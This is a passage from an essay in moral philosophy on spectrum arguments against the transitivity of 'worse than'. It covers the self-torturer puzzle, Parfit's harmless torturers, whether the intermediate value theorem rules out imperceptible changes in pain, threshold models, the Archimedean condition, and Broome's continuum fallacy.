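To explain why the steps keep looking attractive, Voorhoeve and Binmore consider a revised puzzle, due to Carlson, in which the man admits that a step may hurt a little more but thinks the $10,000 well worth it. They suggest that he is using similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut studied by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. People who use it compare options one feature at a time. If one option is better on every feature, they take it. If the options are similar on one feature but not on the other, they ignore the similar feature. They try another method only if neither rule settles the choice.

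The shortcut can lead to circular choices. Suppose an employer scores three applicants for intelligence and experience. Xavier gets 2 and 6, Yvonne 3 and 4, and Zoe 4 and 2. The employer treats scores one point apart as similar, and when the shortcut gives no answer, she chooses the more intelligent applicant. Xavier and Yvonne are similar in intelligence, so she chooses Xavier for his greater experience. She chooses Yvonne over Zoe for the same reason. But Xavier and Zoe are similar in neither intelligence nor experience, so the shortcut gives no answer, and she chooses Zoe.

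Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in circles like this by arranging the options in a suitable series. When he told them what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

Neighbouring settings on the dial are similar in pain but not in money, so the man decides by the money every time. He never asks whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort. He first takes the pain into account when he compares setting 1,000 with setting 0, and by then it is overwhelming. Voorhoeve and Binmore don't think this shortcut is foolish, since it saves effort and most situations aren't designed to exploit it, but here it leads to a result he regrets. They conclude that he should revise his preferences, and that their circularity is no evidence against transitivity.

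They propose that he compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour, and ask how much money would make him indifferent between the two. He might want $60,000 to forgo setting 11 but pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, which would make 11 better than 749. This method can't show that his preferences ought to be transitive, because it gives every setting a number, and numbers always form a transitive order. They also propose a more informative check, in which he repeats the exercise with 1,000 as the baseline and sees whether the order stays the same. They don't report that anyone has done this, but they cite Tversky's finding that people's choices are transitive when the options are far enough apart.

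Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a shortcut is misleading the self-torturer. Tversky's subjects saw their mistake once he pointed it out, whereas people who understand the self-torturer's problem still don't know which preference to give up. They also argue that a shortcut can mislead only if there is something for it to get wrong. The self-torturer's preferences aren't estimates of anything, because those preferences determine what counts as a good trade for him.

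The second reply is weaker against the chain, where the judgments concern which outcome is worse. Anyone who thinks that such judgments can be true must allow that a shortcut can distort them. This shortcut is easy to take in the water chain, because neighbouring temperatures are similar but the numbers of victims are not. We may therefore judge the cooler water worse without having weighed the relief it brings.

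The verdict may still be correct. The self-torturer's payments total a fixed $10 million, which is too little to make up for the pain. In the chain, the number of victims grows a hundredfold at every step, which may more than outweigh the change in pain. But our readiness to accept a step is poor evidence that the increase in victims is large enough.

### Stopping without a best place to stop

Quinn argued that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if he would later prefer to go one step further. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, changes his mind and stops at 26. He is richer, and he can't tell his pain from the pain he planned for. Michael Bratman, who defends a similar plan, expects that a man who passes his chosen point will slide all the way to the end. But a rational man knows that the end is unacceptable, so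 he has good reason to expect to stop before it.

They think instead that the man has two vague projects, to make enough money and to lead a relatively pain-free life. Writing a book is a project of the same kind. No single minute of typing is necessary for it, since you could always read one more newspaper article and still finish. But if you always choose the article, you won't have a book. So your conduct over the year can be irrational even though nothing you did at any one moment was. Similarly, the project of leading a relatively pain-free life lets the man stop at many different settings, as long as he doesn't go too far. Barry faces only one choice, so his project has no bearing on it, and he should take the money.

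This is good advice for someone with a dial in his hand, but wanting to avoid pain may not be a vague project. According to the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), our interest in avoiding pain is graded. We want less pain rather than more, not some vague level of comfort. If so, every step counts for a little and we are back to weighing pain against money. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), also thinks that their argument fails for the self-torturer. He accepts that there is no sharp point at which the money stops being worth the pain, but he attributes this to vagueness in how much the man values each. The 251st step in the table would then be one of many borderline cases. White finds both Quinn's plan and the vague project incomplete as answers, and his doughnut example shows why one might. I can believe without contradiction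 that a lifetime of doughnuts is bad for me and that today's is harmless, so it is hard to see how the first belief should guide what I do today.

The vague project doesn't help with the chain, because nobody there is choosing when to stop. The question is whether the last outcome is worse than the first. As Asgeirsson explains, Quinn thought that a rational person's preferences could run in a circle but that "better than" could not. On his view, some turn of the dial makes things worse, even though the man has reason to prefer it. The self-torturer therefore gives less support to Rachels and Temkin than it seems to.

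### The harmless torturers

In the self-torturer's case one person bears all the unnoticed costs. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, spreads them over many people, and he begins with a benefit. A thousand wounded men suffer from intense thirst. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the men will share whatever it holds equally. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he wouldn't notice. Parfit considers two claims:

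- **(A)** Someone's pain can't become better or worse if that person could not possibly notice any difference.
- **(B)** "At least as bad as", applied to pains, is transitive.

Suppose that a hundred pints are already in the cart. By (A), the next pint leaves each man's thirst at least as painful as before, and so does each pint after it. By (B), the men are no better off after all the remaining 900 pints. A full pint each would then relieve their thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd, so (A) or (B) is false.

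Parfit rejects (A). In his view a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the sufferer minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he sees no reason why they couldn't also make them about pain.

He then describes the Bad Old Days, in which each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, who already feels mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they inflict severe pain. In the next case, the Harmless Torturers, the same torturers each press a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

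Surely the torturers act as wrongly as they did before. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because of its effects on others even if nobody could notice those effects.

It is less clear why the acts are wrong. If pain can become imperceptibly worse, they are wrong because each torturer adds a thousandth of the severe pain to each of a thousand victims, and so causes as much suffering as when he tortured one victim alone. Someone who accepts (A) can't give this explanation, because (A) implies that no torturer harms anybody. For them, Parfit suggests that, roughly, an act is wrong if the agent knows that he belongs to a group whose members together cause suffering, and that they cause the most when all of them act.

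The principle faces a problem if (A) is true. If one torturer stayed at home, nobody would notice, so by (A) the victims would suffer just as much. It would then be false that the torturers cause the most suffering only when all of them act. Parfit says the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he doesn't give.

To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagines that only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as 500 turns would produce. The torturer presses the button once, knowing that nobody will notice and that no group is acting with him. Parfit is inclined to think that this Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers the less controversial appeal to groups.

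Kagan (2011) describes the general difficulty for consequentialists in cases where the results are bad if enough people act, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. Arntzenius and McCarthy apply their answer to the self-torturer to such cases too, and it might work as follows. Suppose that felt pain rises in jumps, as Graff suggested for colour, and that a thousand turns of the switch take each of the thousand victims through 100 jumps, each too small to notice. For any one victim, nine presses in ten then change nothing. If the victims' jumps come at different points, each torturer causes about 100 jumps among them. If they all come at the same points, 900 torturers make no difference and the other 100 each raise the pain of every victim. A torturer who doesn't know which group he is in still causes 100 jumps on average, as many as it takes to bring one victim from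 mild pain to severe pain.

So the dispute over whether each press does harm matters less than it appears. The expected harm is the same whether pain rises smoothly, so that every press does a little harm, or in jumps, so that some presses do a lot and most do none. Even the Single Torturer can't excuse himself unless he knows that no jump comes at the 501st turn. Only those who accept (A) can say that no press harms anyone, and they have to give up the transitivity of "at least as bad as".

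The same reasoning applies to the water chain. If its 9,000 unnoticed reductions together remove the whole difference between torture and discomfort, then on average each removes a nine-thousandth of it. The case for a step therefore has to be that, at every point in the chain, having a hundred times as many victims outweighs that share of relief, not that the relief is too small to count.

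## What the intermediate value theorem does and does not prove

Adding up unnoticed reductions in pain makes sense only if such reductions are possible. In March 2026 the blogger Linch, a colleague of Bentham's Bulldog, commented that a continuous chain of imperceptibly lower suffering is mathematically impossible. He thought the argument could probably do without the word "imperceptible", though he called the repair tricky. The comment, reprinted in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, contains no proof and only links to Linch's discussion of the intermediate value theorem, a basic result about continuous functions.

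Linch (2025), in *Unknown Knowns*, informally describes the theorem as the claim that a continuous function can't get from one value to another without taking all the values between them. He infers that there must always be tipping points. One of his examples concerns people who think their choice to eat meat makes no difference because shops buy in bulk. If a shop orders 2,000 pounds of chicken at one level of demand and 3,000 at a higher one, somebody's purchase must tip the order from one to the other. In a footnote, he adds that Parfit's discussion of imperceptible torture is probably incompatible with the theorem.

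Linch doesn't explain how the theorem rules out the chain, so any derivation is a reconstruction. There are two plausible ones, but the theorem first needs to be stated more carefully.

### The theorem and its conditions

Let *f* be a function that assigns a real number to every real number from *a* to *b*. It is continuous if, for every point *c* in that range and every margin ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that *f*(*x*) is within ε of *f*(*c*) whenever *x* is within δ of *c*. The theorem is that if *f* is continuous, then every value *y* between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) equals *f*(*c*) for at least one point *c* between *a* and *b*.

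Suppose that felt intensity rises continuously from 1 in water at 110 degrees to 10 in water at 200. Then it must be exactly 5 at some temperature. To find that temperature, we can check the pain at the midpoint, 155 degrees, keeping the lower half of the range if it is above 5 and the upper half otherwise. After 20 such halvings, the remaining range is less than a ten-thousandth of a degree wide, with a pain of at most 5 at its lower end and more than 5 at its upper end. The ranges close in on a single temperature. By continuity, the pain there can't be above 5, because it is at most 5 at temperatures as close as you like, and it can't be below 5 for the corresponding reason.

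The proof needs a continuous function and a number line without gaps, and the theorem fails without either. If the line has gaps, the ranges can close in on a gap instead of a number. A reader of Linch's post gave an example. On the rational numbers (the fractions), x² is continuous and goes from 0 to 4 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it never equals 2, because no fraction has 2 as its square.

The theorem's other condition is continuity, and the chicken order doesn't meet it, since it jumps from 2,000 pounds to 3,000 without ever being 2,500. Several readers pointed this out. Linch accepted that the theorem doesn't cover such cases, but replied that someone who doesn't know where the jumps are should often treat the effect as if it were continuous. Another reader gave the example of hurrying to a station without knowing the timetable and arriving 10 seconds earlier than you would have. If trains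 leave every 10 minutes, you have a 1 in 60 chance of catching a train you would have missed, which saves you 600 seconds, so on average you save 10 seconds.

The theorem helps a defender of the chain more than a critic. If felt intensity varies continuously with temperature from 10 to 1, we can divide that range into 9,000 equal steps of 0.001, and by the theorem there is a temperature for each level. Continuity therefore guarantees a chain whose felt steps are as small as we like. There is also a temperature at which the pain passes 5, but the pain does not change abruptly there, because it is almost the same just above that temperature as just below it.

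Fara made a similar point about colour. *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009), a blog post, quotes her condition for a change of colour to look continuous: for any amount of change, the colour must look to change by less than that amount within every sufficiently narrow region. She doesn't require any region to look the same colour throughout. In the same way, pain can ease continuously as water cools even if every drop in temperature, however small, eases it a little.

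### Why a finite chain needs only a sum

The first reconstruction takes "imperceptible" to mean that a step makes no felt difference at all. Let the chain have temperatures x₀, x₁, …, x_N, and let f(x) be the felt intensity at temperature x. Then

f(x_N) − f(x₀) = [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(x_N) − f(x_(N−1))].

On the right, every term except the first and the last cancels. Cooling the water from 200 degrees to 100, about body temperature, takes 10,000 steps of 0.01 degrees. If each step changed the pain by exactly zero, the total change would be 10,000 × 0 = 0, and a warm bath would hurt as much as scalding water. It doesn't, so at least one step changes the pain.

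This argument is sound, but it does not depend on the intermediate value theorem. It works on any finite list of numbers, even if pain is not continuous or the number line has gaps. The reader who gave the x² example made the same point, and Linch agreed that he had the mathematics slightly wrong and wished he had a better name for the idea.

The sum also proves less than the phrase "tipping points" suggests. If the pain falls by 9 units in all, the average fall per step is 0.0009, so at least one step must lower it by that much or more. But every step could lower it by exactly 0.0009, so the sum does not require a step that anyone would notice.

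So the sum refutes the claim that pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice. Parfit rejected that claim himself, and his argument about the cart of water relies on much the same reasoning as the sum. Linch's footnote is therefore a good objection to the view that the harmless torturers do no harm, but not to Parfit's view that each makes the pain imperceptibly worse.

### If pain comes in separate levels

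The second reconstruction does use the theorem. Suppose that there are no unnoticed differences in pain, so that two pains either feel alike or differ noticeably. Felt intensity would then come in separate levels, say the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A continuous function that takes only these values must be constant, because if the pain were 7 at one temperature and 6 at another, then by the theorem it would be 6.5 somewhere in between, and there is no such level. Pain could therefore change only in noticeable jumps, and a continuous chain of imperceptibly lower suffering would indeed be impossible.

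This is the best case for Linch's claim, and it is valid. But it depends on the premise that there are no unnoticed differences in pain, which is a claim about experience rather than mathematics. The example of a headache that eases unnoticed all afternoon suggests that this premise is doubtful. *Perceptual indiscriminability* also argues that our limited ability to discriminate, together with a plausible physical assumption, implies that series of unnoticeable changes are possible.

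The spectrum argument does not require pain to fall continuously, so separate levels of pain would not by themselves undermine it. If the levels were closer together than anyone could notice, as Fara suggested for the stripes of a colour spectrum, the pain would fall in thousands of tiny jumps.

In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee argues that we couldn't tell whether a smoothly easing pain is continuous by paying attention to it. The paper's examples include a gradually rising pitch and the feeling of a room slowly warming up. We find no gaps in these experiences, but Lee proposes that they may be *contiguous* instead of continuous, which means roughly that neighbouring values on one scale go with neighbouring values on another. A melody that goes from C to F sharp skips notes, so we hear a gap. A pain that goes from level 20 to 19 and then to 18 as the water cools doesn't skip any level,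 so we would feel no gap, although there is no level between 19 and 18. Lee doesn't need to assume that some changes are too small for us to notice, so even someone who thinks that we know our own pains perfectly could accept a smooth descent through separate levels. Linch's conclusion follows only if each level is also noticeably different from the next.

Pain can also come in separate levels while its average changes continuously, for the same reason as in the train example. Suppose the water produces a signal of 6.3, random fluctuations add an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the bather feels the whole-number part of the total. She feels level 7 in 30 percent of cases and level 6 in the rest, which is 6.3 on average. If the water is cooled until the signal is 6.29, she feels level 7 in 29 percent of cases. The average pain of a large crowd then falls by 0.01,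 even though each person's pain is at a whole level.

### Continuity has to be assumed twice

Temperature, felt intensity and badness are different quantities, so continuity could fail in two places. Felt intensity might jump as the water cools, or badness might jump as felt intensity falls. If both relations are continuous, badness is a continuous function of temperature. But the intermediate value theorem can't show that either relation is continuous, because continuity is one of its assumptions.

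The first link is partly an empirical question. Hardy and colleagues found a threshold and a ceiling for pain from heat, but measurements based on noticeable differences can't show whether pain rises between them continuously or in steps too small to notice. Physiology may not settle the matter either. Lee distinguishes whether the brain processes behind an experience are continuous from whether the experience itself is, and answering one question answers the other only if the processes and the experience must have the same structure.

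The second link is a matter for ethics. Grilo (2026), in *All pains are comparable?*, tries to settle both together by making the steps extremely small. He imagines someone holding a hand in hot water and thinks there is surely no temperature at which another 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C would make the pain incomparably worse. He thinks the same about moving one electron by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ metres, and concludes that the pains of any two states of a human body are comparable. He then extends the argument to other organisms, which share a common ancestor with us, and says that he would rather warm slightly cold soil for enough nematodes than prevent a trillion human-years of extreme torture.

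Grilo divides the range from 50 to 100 °C into 5 × 10¹⁰¹ steps of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C. His argument requires the pains on either side of every step to be comparable with certainty, which he considers its weakest part. If the probability were only 99 percent for each step, he calculates, pains a thousand steps apart would be comparable with a probability of 0.004 percent. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they hardly are, because anyone who doubts one step probably doubts the general principle behind all of them. The main difficulty is that the principle may hold nearly everywhere and fail at one place.

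### Thresholds in nature

Nature has many such places. Avi Parrack, another colleague of Bentham's Bulldog, imagines a thimble holding a single molecule of water. Each step warms the thimble by a tiny amount and multiplies the number of molecules by 100,000, so each step surely leaves more water in it. But after enough steps the water has evaporated and the thimble is empty. (The fifth step would require about 300 millilitres of water, so the example needs a bigger vessel.) Parrack adds that magnets and superconductors also change abruptly at critical temperatures, and he distrusts any argument that treats tiny changes as harmless because they are tiny.

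Bentham's Bulldog replies by granting that small changes can have large effects. Water boils because a physical process starts at a certain temperature, but badness isn't the effect of such a process. If no number of slightly milder pains can outweigh a given pain, then a very small difference must matter enormously in itself.

That reply works for the second link but not for the first, because pain *is* the effect of a physical process and could have thresholds. One commenter under Grilo's post points out that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a continuous change in its input produces an all-or-nothing output. Elif, commenting on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, puts a threshold at 44 °C, where certain heat receptors in the skin open and the signal to the brain changes from a warning about heat to an alarm about tissue damage.

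But these are facts about single cells and receptors, and a pain involves a great many of them. A stronger stimulus makes nerves fire more often and activates more fibres, so the total can vary finely even if each part is all-or-nothing. The receptor threshold is also in the wrong place for Elif's purpose. It is 44 °C (about 111 °F), near the end of the water chain, so a jump there would separate mild pain from hardly any pain. Elif puts the onset of the worst agony at 53 °C (about 127 °F), and attributes that boundary to the breakdown of proteins and of clear thought, not to a receptor opening.

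Even a real jump in felt intensity would not refute the spectrum argument. If cooling the water by 0.01 degrees took the pain from 7 to 5, the water chain would contain one large step, and the trade-off premise covers only slight ones. But a defender could look for another chain of small steps from 7 to 5, such as one that uses pressure instead of heat, or argue that enough pains at 5 outweigh a pain at 7 anyway.

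A commenter had said that a magnet's power to attract iron vanishes abruptly at the Curie temperature *T*_C, above which iron is no longer magnetic by itself. Grilo replies that the magnetisation fades smoothly to zero. For iron just below *T*_C, it is proportional to (*T*_C − *T*)^0.34. He also argues that even if the magnetisation dropped suddenly, its value above *T*_C would still be comparable with its value below, because it would be 0 times as large.

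Grilo is right about the magnet, but the example counts against his argument. If one magnetisation is 0 times another, no number of pieces of hot iron will add up to a magnet. The example has no jumps, yet there is still a point beyond which quantity can't make up for the loss. Comparability in Grilo's sense is therefore not enough to show that sufficiently many mild pains outweigh a torture.

### A weight that fades to nothing

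We can build a model of pain that behaves like the magnet. Give torture an intensity of 1, and let the badness of a group of pains be the sum of their weights. A pain of intensity *i* has the weight

w(i) = max(0, i − 0.4),

which means *i* − 0.4 for pains above 0.4 and zero for all the others. One torture weighs 0.6.

| Intensity | Weight of one pain | Pains needed to outweigh one torture |
|---|---|---|
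| 0.5 | 0.1 | more than 6 |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | more than 60 |
| 0.401 | 0.001 | more than 600 |
| 0.4 | 0 | no number is enough |

The weight is continuous in intensity, and lowering the intensity by some amount never lowers the weight by more than that amount. But no number of pains of intensity 0.4 or below outweighs a torture.

In a chain that runs through this model in steps of 0.01, the first 59 steps all pass the test. The step from 1 to 0.99 needs two victims in place of each one, and the step from 0.42 to 0.41 needs three. A hundredfold increase in victims is far more than any of the 59 needs. The sixtieth step, from 0.41 to 0.40, fails however large the increase. Someone who checked a few steps and generalised would probably miss it.

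Is the failure as abrupt as the leap to infinity in the graph that Bentham's Bulldog described? A reader named Raph objected that such a graph could be continuous, and pointed to graphs by Aaron Bergman that show how. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that he had put it badly, but replied that the badness would still be finite at one intensity and not finite at another only 0.001 higher.

Both are right about the table. The number of pains needed is 0.6/(*i* − 0.4), which grows smoothly without limit as *i* falls towards 0.4, so there is no last finite value before *i* reaches 0.4. However, 600 pains are enough at 0.401, and no number is enough at 0.4. That step makes a difference of only 0.001 for a single victim, but for a crowd of 10¹⁰⁰ it makes a difference of 10⁹⁷, equivalent to more than 10⁹⁷ tortures. Continuity in the badness of each pain does not rule out large differences between crowds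 of unlimited size.

In the model, mild pains are not bad at all, which is an obvious flaw. A critic could repair it by adding a second scale that matters only when two outcomes tie on the first. Two headaches would then be worse than one, though no number of headaches would outweigh a torture. Bentham's Bulldog recognises views of this kind, on which a dust speck counts for zero, or for an infinitesimal amount, on the scale that measures tortures. Continuity can't settle whether any such threshold is believable, which is a question about the trade-off premise.

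Two other weight functions show how little continuity matters here. If the weight is i², which is also continuous, a pain at 0.1 weighs 0.01, and more than 100 such pains outweigh a torture. If the weight is 1 for every pain at 0.5 or above and 0.001 for every pain below that, the function jumps at 0.5, but more than 1,000 mild pains still outweigh a torture. The conclusion depends on whether a mild pain has a weight above zero, and continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

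### The Archimedean condition

The model violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that for any two positive quantities, some whole number of copies of the smaller exceeds the larger. Lengths satisfy it, since enough millimetres add up to more than any given distance. For pains, it means that enough of any lesser pain outweigh any greater one. On the repaired model, a headache is bad and torture is worse, but no number of headaches outweighs the torture.

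Raph's main complaint was that the trade-off premise assumes this condition without argument. In his view, the premise is intuitive only if we already think of suffering as lying on an Archimedean numerical scale, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the chain needs no precise scale of pain, only the idea of making a pain a bit less intense again and again. He says we could even vary a physical cause instead. One person lies for ten minutes under a weight that is extremely painful but not quite fatal, then 100,000 people lie under a weight 0.0001 grams lighter, and so on until the pressure is barely uncomfortable. This shows that we can describe a chain without measuring pain, but it doesn't answer Raph's complaint, which is about what happens to badness at each step.

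The complaint that the argument assumes its conclusion is partly right. Suppose every pain has a positive real number as its weight and the weights add up. Then more than 600,000 pains of weight 0.000001 outweigh a torture of weight 0.6, and the argument doesn't need the chain. Anyone who finds the trade-off premise obvious because she pictures pain this way has assumed the conclusion.

But the premise requires the Archimedean condition only between neighbours in the chain, and someone could accept it there without any opinion about headaches and torture. The finite chain and transitivity then extend the condition to the two ends. The argument isn't circular, but someone who is sure that the condition fails between the ends has a reason to expect it to fail between some pair of neighbours. In the model it fails at 0.4, and we could not have predicted that from the small steps or the smooth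 curve.

### A heap paradox without steps

If continuity isn't enough, a stronger principle about limits might be. Philosophers have formulated a version of the heap paradox that runs along a continuous line, without separate grains or steps. It relies on the principle, which Graham Priest attributes to Leibniz, that what is true up to the limit is true at the limit.

For pain, the argument would go as follows. Call an intensity *outweighing* if some number of pains at that intensity outweighs a torture. Intensity 1 is outweighing, since two tortures are worse than one. Suppose that some lower intensities are not. Because the real numbers have no gaps, there must be a boundary, with every intensity above it outweighing and none below it. The slogan then implies a contradiction, since the boundary is outweighing if we approach it from above but not if we approach it from below. So every intensity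 down to the faintest pain must be outweighing.

The argument needs the real numbers because it needs a boundary. On the fractions between 0 and 2, the property "has a square greater than 2" is false at 0 and true at 2, but no fraction marks the boundary, so the slogan never leads to a contradiction. For the same reason, x² goes from 0 to 4 on these fractions without ever equalling 2.

Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan presented a more general form of the puzzle in 2010, for spaces rather than lines. Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests reversing their argument to support the claim that heap paradoxes can't arise in a "cohesive" environment (roughly, one that doesn't split into separate parts). On this reading, the argument shows that no property can both change along an unbroken line and obey the slogan throughout, not that a vague property must spread from one end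 to the other.

Many ordinary properties can hold at every step towards a limit but fail at the limit itself. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all less than 1, but their limit is 1. In general, continuity preserves "at least" and "at most" in the limit, but not "more than" or "less than". If a continuous weight is above zero at every intensity above a given one, it follows only that the weight at the given intensity is zero or more. Outweighing requires a weight above zero, so it can be lost at the limit.

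In the model, this happens at 0.4, which is not outweighing although every intensity above it is. A defender could go from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.425 and 0.4125, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. If she replaced each victim with three at every step, each step would be a change for the worse. She could go on forever without finding a false step, but she would never reach 0.4.

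## Do the steps ever reach the mild pain?

A defender of the chain who keeps halving her steps is in the position of Achilles in a paradox by Zeno, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC. Achilles gives a tortoise a start in a race. He runs to the place where it was, but by then it has moved on, so he runs to its new place, and so on without end. Suppose that he covers 10 metres a second, that the tortoise covers 1, and that its start is 100 metres. The stages of his run end at 100, 110, 111, 111.1 and 111.11 metres, and so on. Every stage takes him further, but none of them ends as far along as 112. (He does pass 112 metres, 11.2 seconds into the race, but the list of stages doesn't get that far.)

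In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003) argue that Rachels and Temkin's case against transitivity is a version of Zeno's paradox. Rachels and Temkin assume that their series of ever milder and longer pains eventually reaches a hangnail. But infinitely many reductions can add up to very little. If a pain starts at intensity 10 and falls by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, halving each time, it never reaches 9.8. If no series of trade-offs leads from the torture to the hangnail, transitivity yields no comparison between them, so someone could accept the trade-offs, the end judgment and transitivity together.

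### Two readings of the trade-off premise

Carlson wrote a reply to this objection, and he traces the trouble to an ambiguity. Rachels and Temkin claim that any pain is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer. "A little less" could mean either of two things:

- **Varying step.** For every pain, whatever its intensity and duration, there is some small reduction in intensity that enough extra time outweighs.
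- **Fixed step.** There is some small reduction in intensity that enough extra time outweighs for every pain, whatever its intensity and duration.

The difference is the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Everybody has a birthday, but no day is everybody's birthday. Similarly, each pain could have its own small reduction that works, although no single reduction works for all pains. The size of the reduction might depend on how intense the pain is or how long it has already lasted.

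Only the fixed-step reading guarantees that the chain reaches the mild pain. If the torture has intensity 10 and the hangnail 1, steps of 0.1 reach the hangnail in 90 moves and steps of 0.001 in 9,000. To show that the varying-step reading gives no such guarantee, Carlson describes a series of levels that get closer and closer to the mild pain. With the same numbers, the levels are 1 + 10/2, 1 + 10/3, 1 + 10/4 and so on, which come to 6, 4.33, 3.5 and so on. The 99th level is 1.1. Each level is lower than the one before, but none reaches 1.

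That series doesn't yet prove Voorhoeve and Binmore right, because another chain might take larger steps and reach the mild pain. A walker who keeps halving her stride can fail to cross a room that she could cross with equal steps. The objection requires a ranking of pains in which every chain that starts from the torture stops before the mild pain.

### A ranking in which every chain stalls

Such rankings are easy to make up. Suppose that a pain of intensity *i* that lasts *d* years has the badness

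i + d/(1 + d).

More intensity or more time always makes a pain worse, but the part that depends on time stays below 1. The steps start with a torture of intensity 10 that lasts two years.

| Intensity | Years | Badness | Further reductions that more time can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10.6667 | any below 0.333 |
| 9.9 | 4 | 10.7000 | any below 0.200 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 10.7091 | any below 0.091 |
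| 9.75 | 25 | 10.7115 | any below 0.038 |
| 9.73 | 60 | 10.7136 | any below 0.016 |
| 9.72 | 160 | 10.7138 | any below 0.006 |

Each pain in the table is worse than the one above it. The chain begins with two reductions of 0.1, but a third is impossible, because even endless pain at 9.7 would have a badness of no more than 10.7, and ten years at 9.8 is already worse than that. The chain can continue with smaller reductions, then still smaller ones. For a pain lasting *d* years, extra time can outweigh any reduction below 1/(1 + *d*), but none of that size or larger.

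Every pain in this ranking has a slightly milder and longer one that is worse, so the trade-off premise is true on the varying-step reading. But every later pain in a chain from the torture must be worse than the torture, whose badness is 10.667. Duration contributes less than 1 to a pain's badness, so the intensity can never fall as low as 9.667.

The ranking is transitive and complete, because every pain gets a number. It is continuous, because a tiny change in intensity or duration changes the badness only a little. It also fits the end judgment, since a pain of intensity 1 has a badness below 2 however long it lasts. A ranking can have all these features at once, so Voorhoeve and Binmore are right that the varying-step premise and the end judgment don't entail that "worse than" is intransitive.

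The ranking improves on the earlier model, in which a pain's weight faded to zero at 0.4. Both block the chain, but the earlier model does so by implying that mild pains are not bad at all, whereas in this ranking every pain is bad and more of it is worse.

However, the formula does not work as a theory of pain, because it makes an instant at intensity 10 worse than a lifetime at 8. The badness is already 10 before any time has passed. We can avoid this by multiplying instead of adding. If the badness is *i* × *d*/(1 + *d*), then an instant of agony has almost no badness, two years at 10 has a badness of 6.67, and no pain of intensity 6.67 or below is as bad as those two years, however long it lasts.

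*Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) discusses a formula of this second kind for populations, proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. A population of *n* people with average welfare *a* gets the score (1 − 0.99ⁿ)*a*. Thomas suggests that a blissful life might have welfare 100 and a drab one 2 or less. Two people at 100 score 1.99, and 528 people at 2 score slightly more. Three people at 100 score 2.97, which no number of people at 2 can match.

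### Carlson's replies

Carlson accepts that Voorhoeve and Binmore found a flaw, but considers it technical and easy to fix. He offers Rachels and Temkin three ways to avoid it.

They could adopt the fixed-step reading, which makes the argument valid. Nothing they wrote rules it out, and Temkin's remark that the pain decreases "slowly, but steadily" slightly favours it. Carlson grants that the fixed-step claim is logically stronger, but as far as he can see it is just as plausible.

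Or they could keep the varying-step reading and deny that there are infinitely many levels of pain. A series that never reaches the mild pain needs infinitely many distinguishable levels, and Carlson thinks people can't tell pains apart finely enough for there to be that many.

Finally, they could drop the general claims and rely on the judgment that at least one suitable sequence exists. Temkin finds this almost undeniable, even if the principles behind it are flawed.

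Carlson doesn't say that the repaired argument is sound, only that a comparison with Zeno is not enough to dismiss it.

### Broome's asymptote

More than twenty years after the objection first appeared, Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, named the mistake the *continuum fallacy* and argued that philosophers keep making it. The fallacy is to suppose that, when a quantity such as the intensity of a pain varies continuously, an endless sequence of falling levels that starts at a high level must eventually reach a given low one. Nobody would believe this when it is stated plainly. Broome suggests that people miss the mistake in the middle of an argument, or because they are used to quantities that come in separate units, for which the supposition is true.

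He finds the fallacy in Temkin's series and credits Voorhoeve and Binmore with spotting it there. In *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010), he had already found it in an argument by Dorsey, whose series runs from the loss of a life down to a headache. Dorsey used the series to argue for a discontinuity in value, but if the series may never reach the headache, it gives no reason to look for a discontinuity.

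Broome's main case, however, is about the size of populations. In a 2016 paper, Parfit considered a premise that Broome calls Substitution, which says that for any group of people whose lives are equally worth living, the existence of some much larger number of people with lives slightly less worth living would be better. Parfit thought that applying this premise repeatedly leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than many wonderful ones. He found the premise plausible but the conclusion unacceptable, so he looked for a way to avoid it and decided that "better than" is an imprecise relation.

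Broome replies that Substitution does not imply that enough lives barely worth living are better than a population of wonderful lives. On a graph with the number of people along the bottom and their wellbeing up the side, a boundary separates the populations that are better than the wonderful one from all the others. The boundary slopes down because a larger population can be better even if its people are a little worse off. Substitution requires that the boundary never becomes permanently flat. But it can keep falling forever while approaching an asymptote, a level that it never passes. If the asymptote lies above the level of a life barely worth living, then no number of such lives is better than the wonderful ones.

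The argument carries over to pain because Broome uses only the order of the levels, not their sizes. He extends it to bad lives himself, with a mirror-image boundary for a population in great suffering. For the torture, the graph has years on the horizontal axis and intensity on the vertical axis, and the curve joins all the pains that are exactly as bad as two years at 10. In the ranking above, the curve passes through 9.87 at 4 years, 9.76 at 10 years and 9.68 at 100 years, and its asymptote is 9.667.

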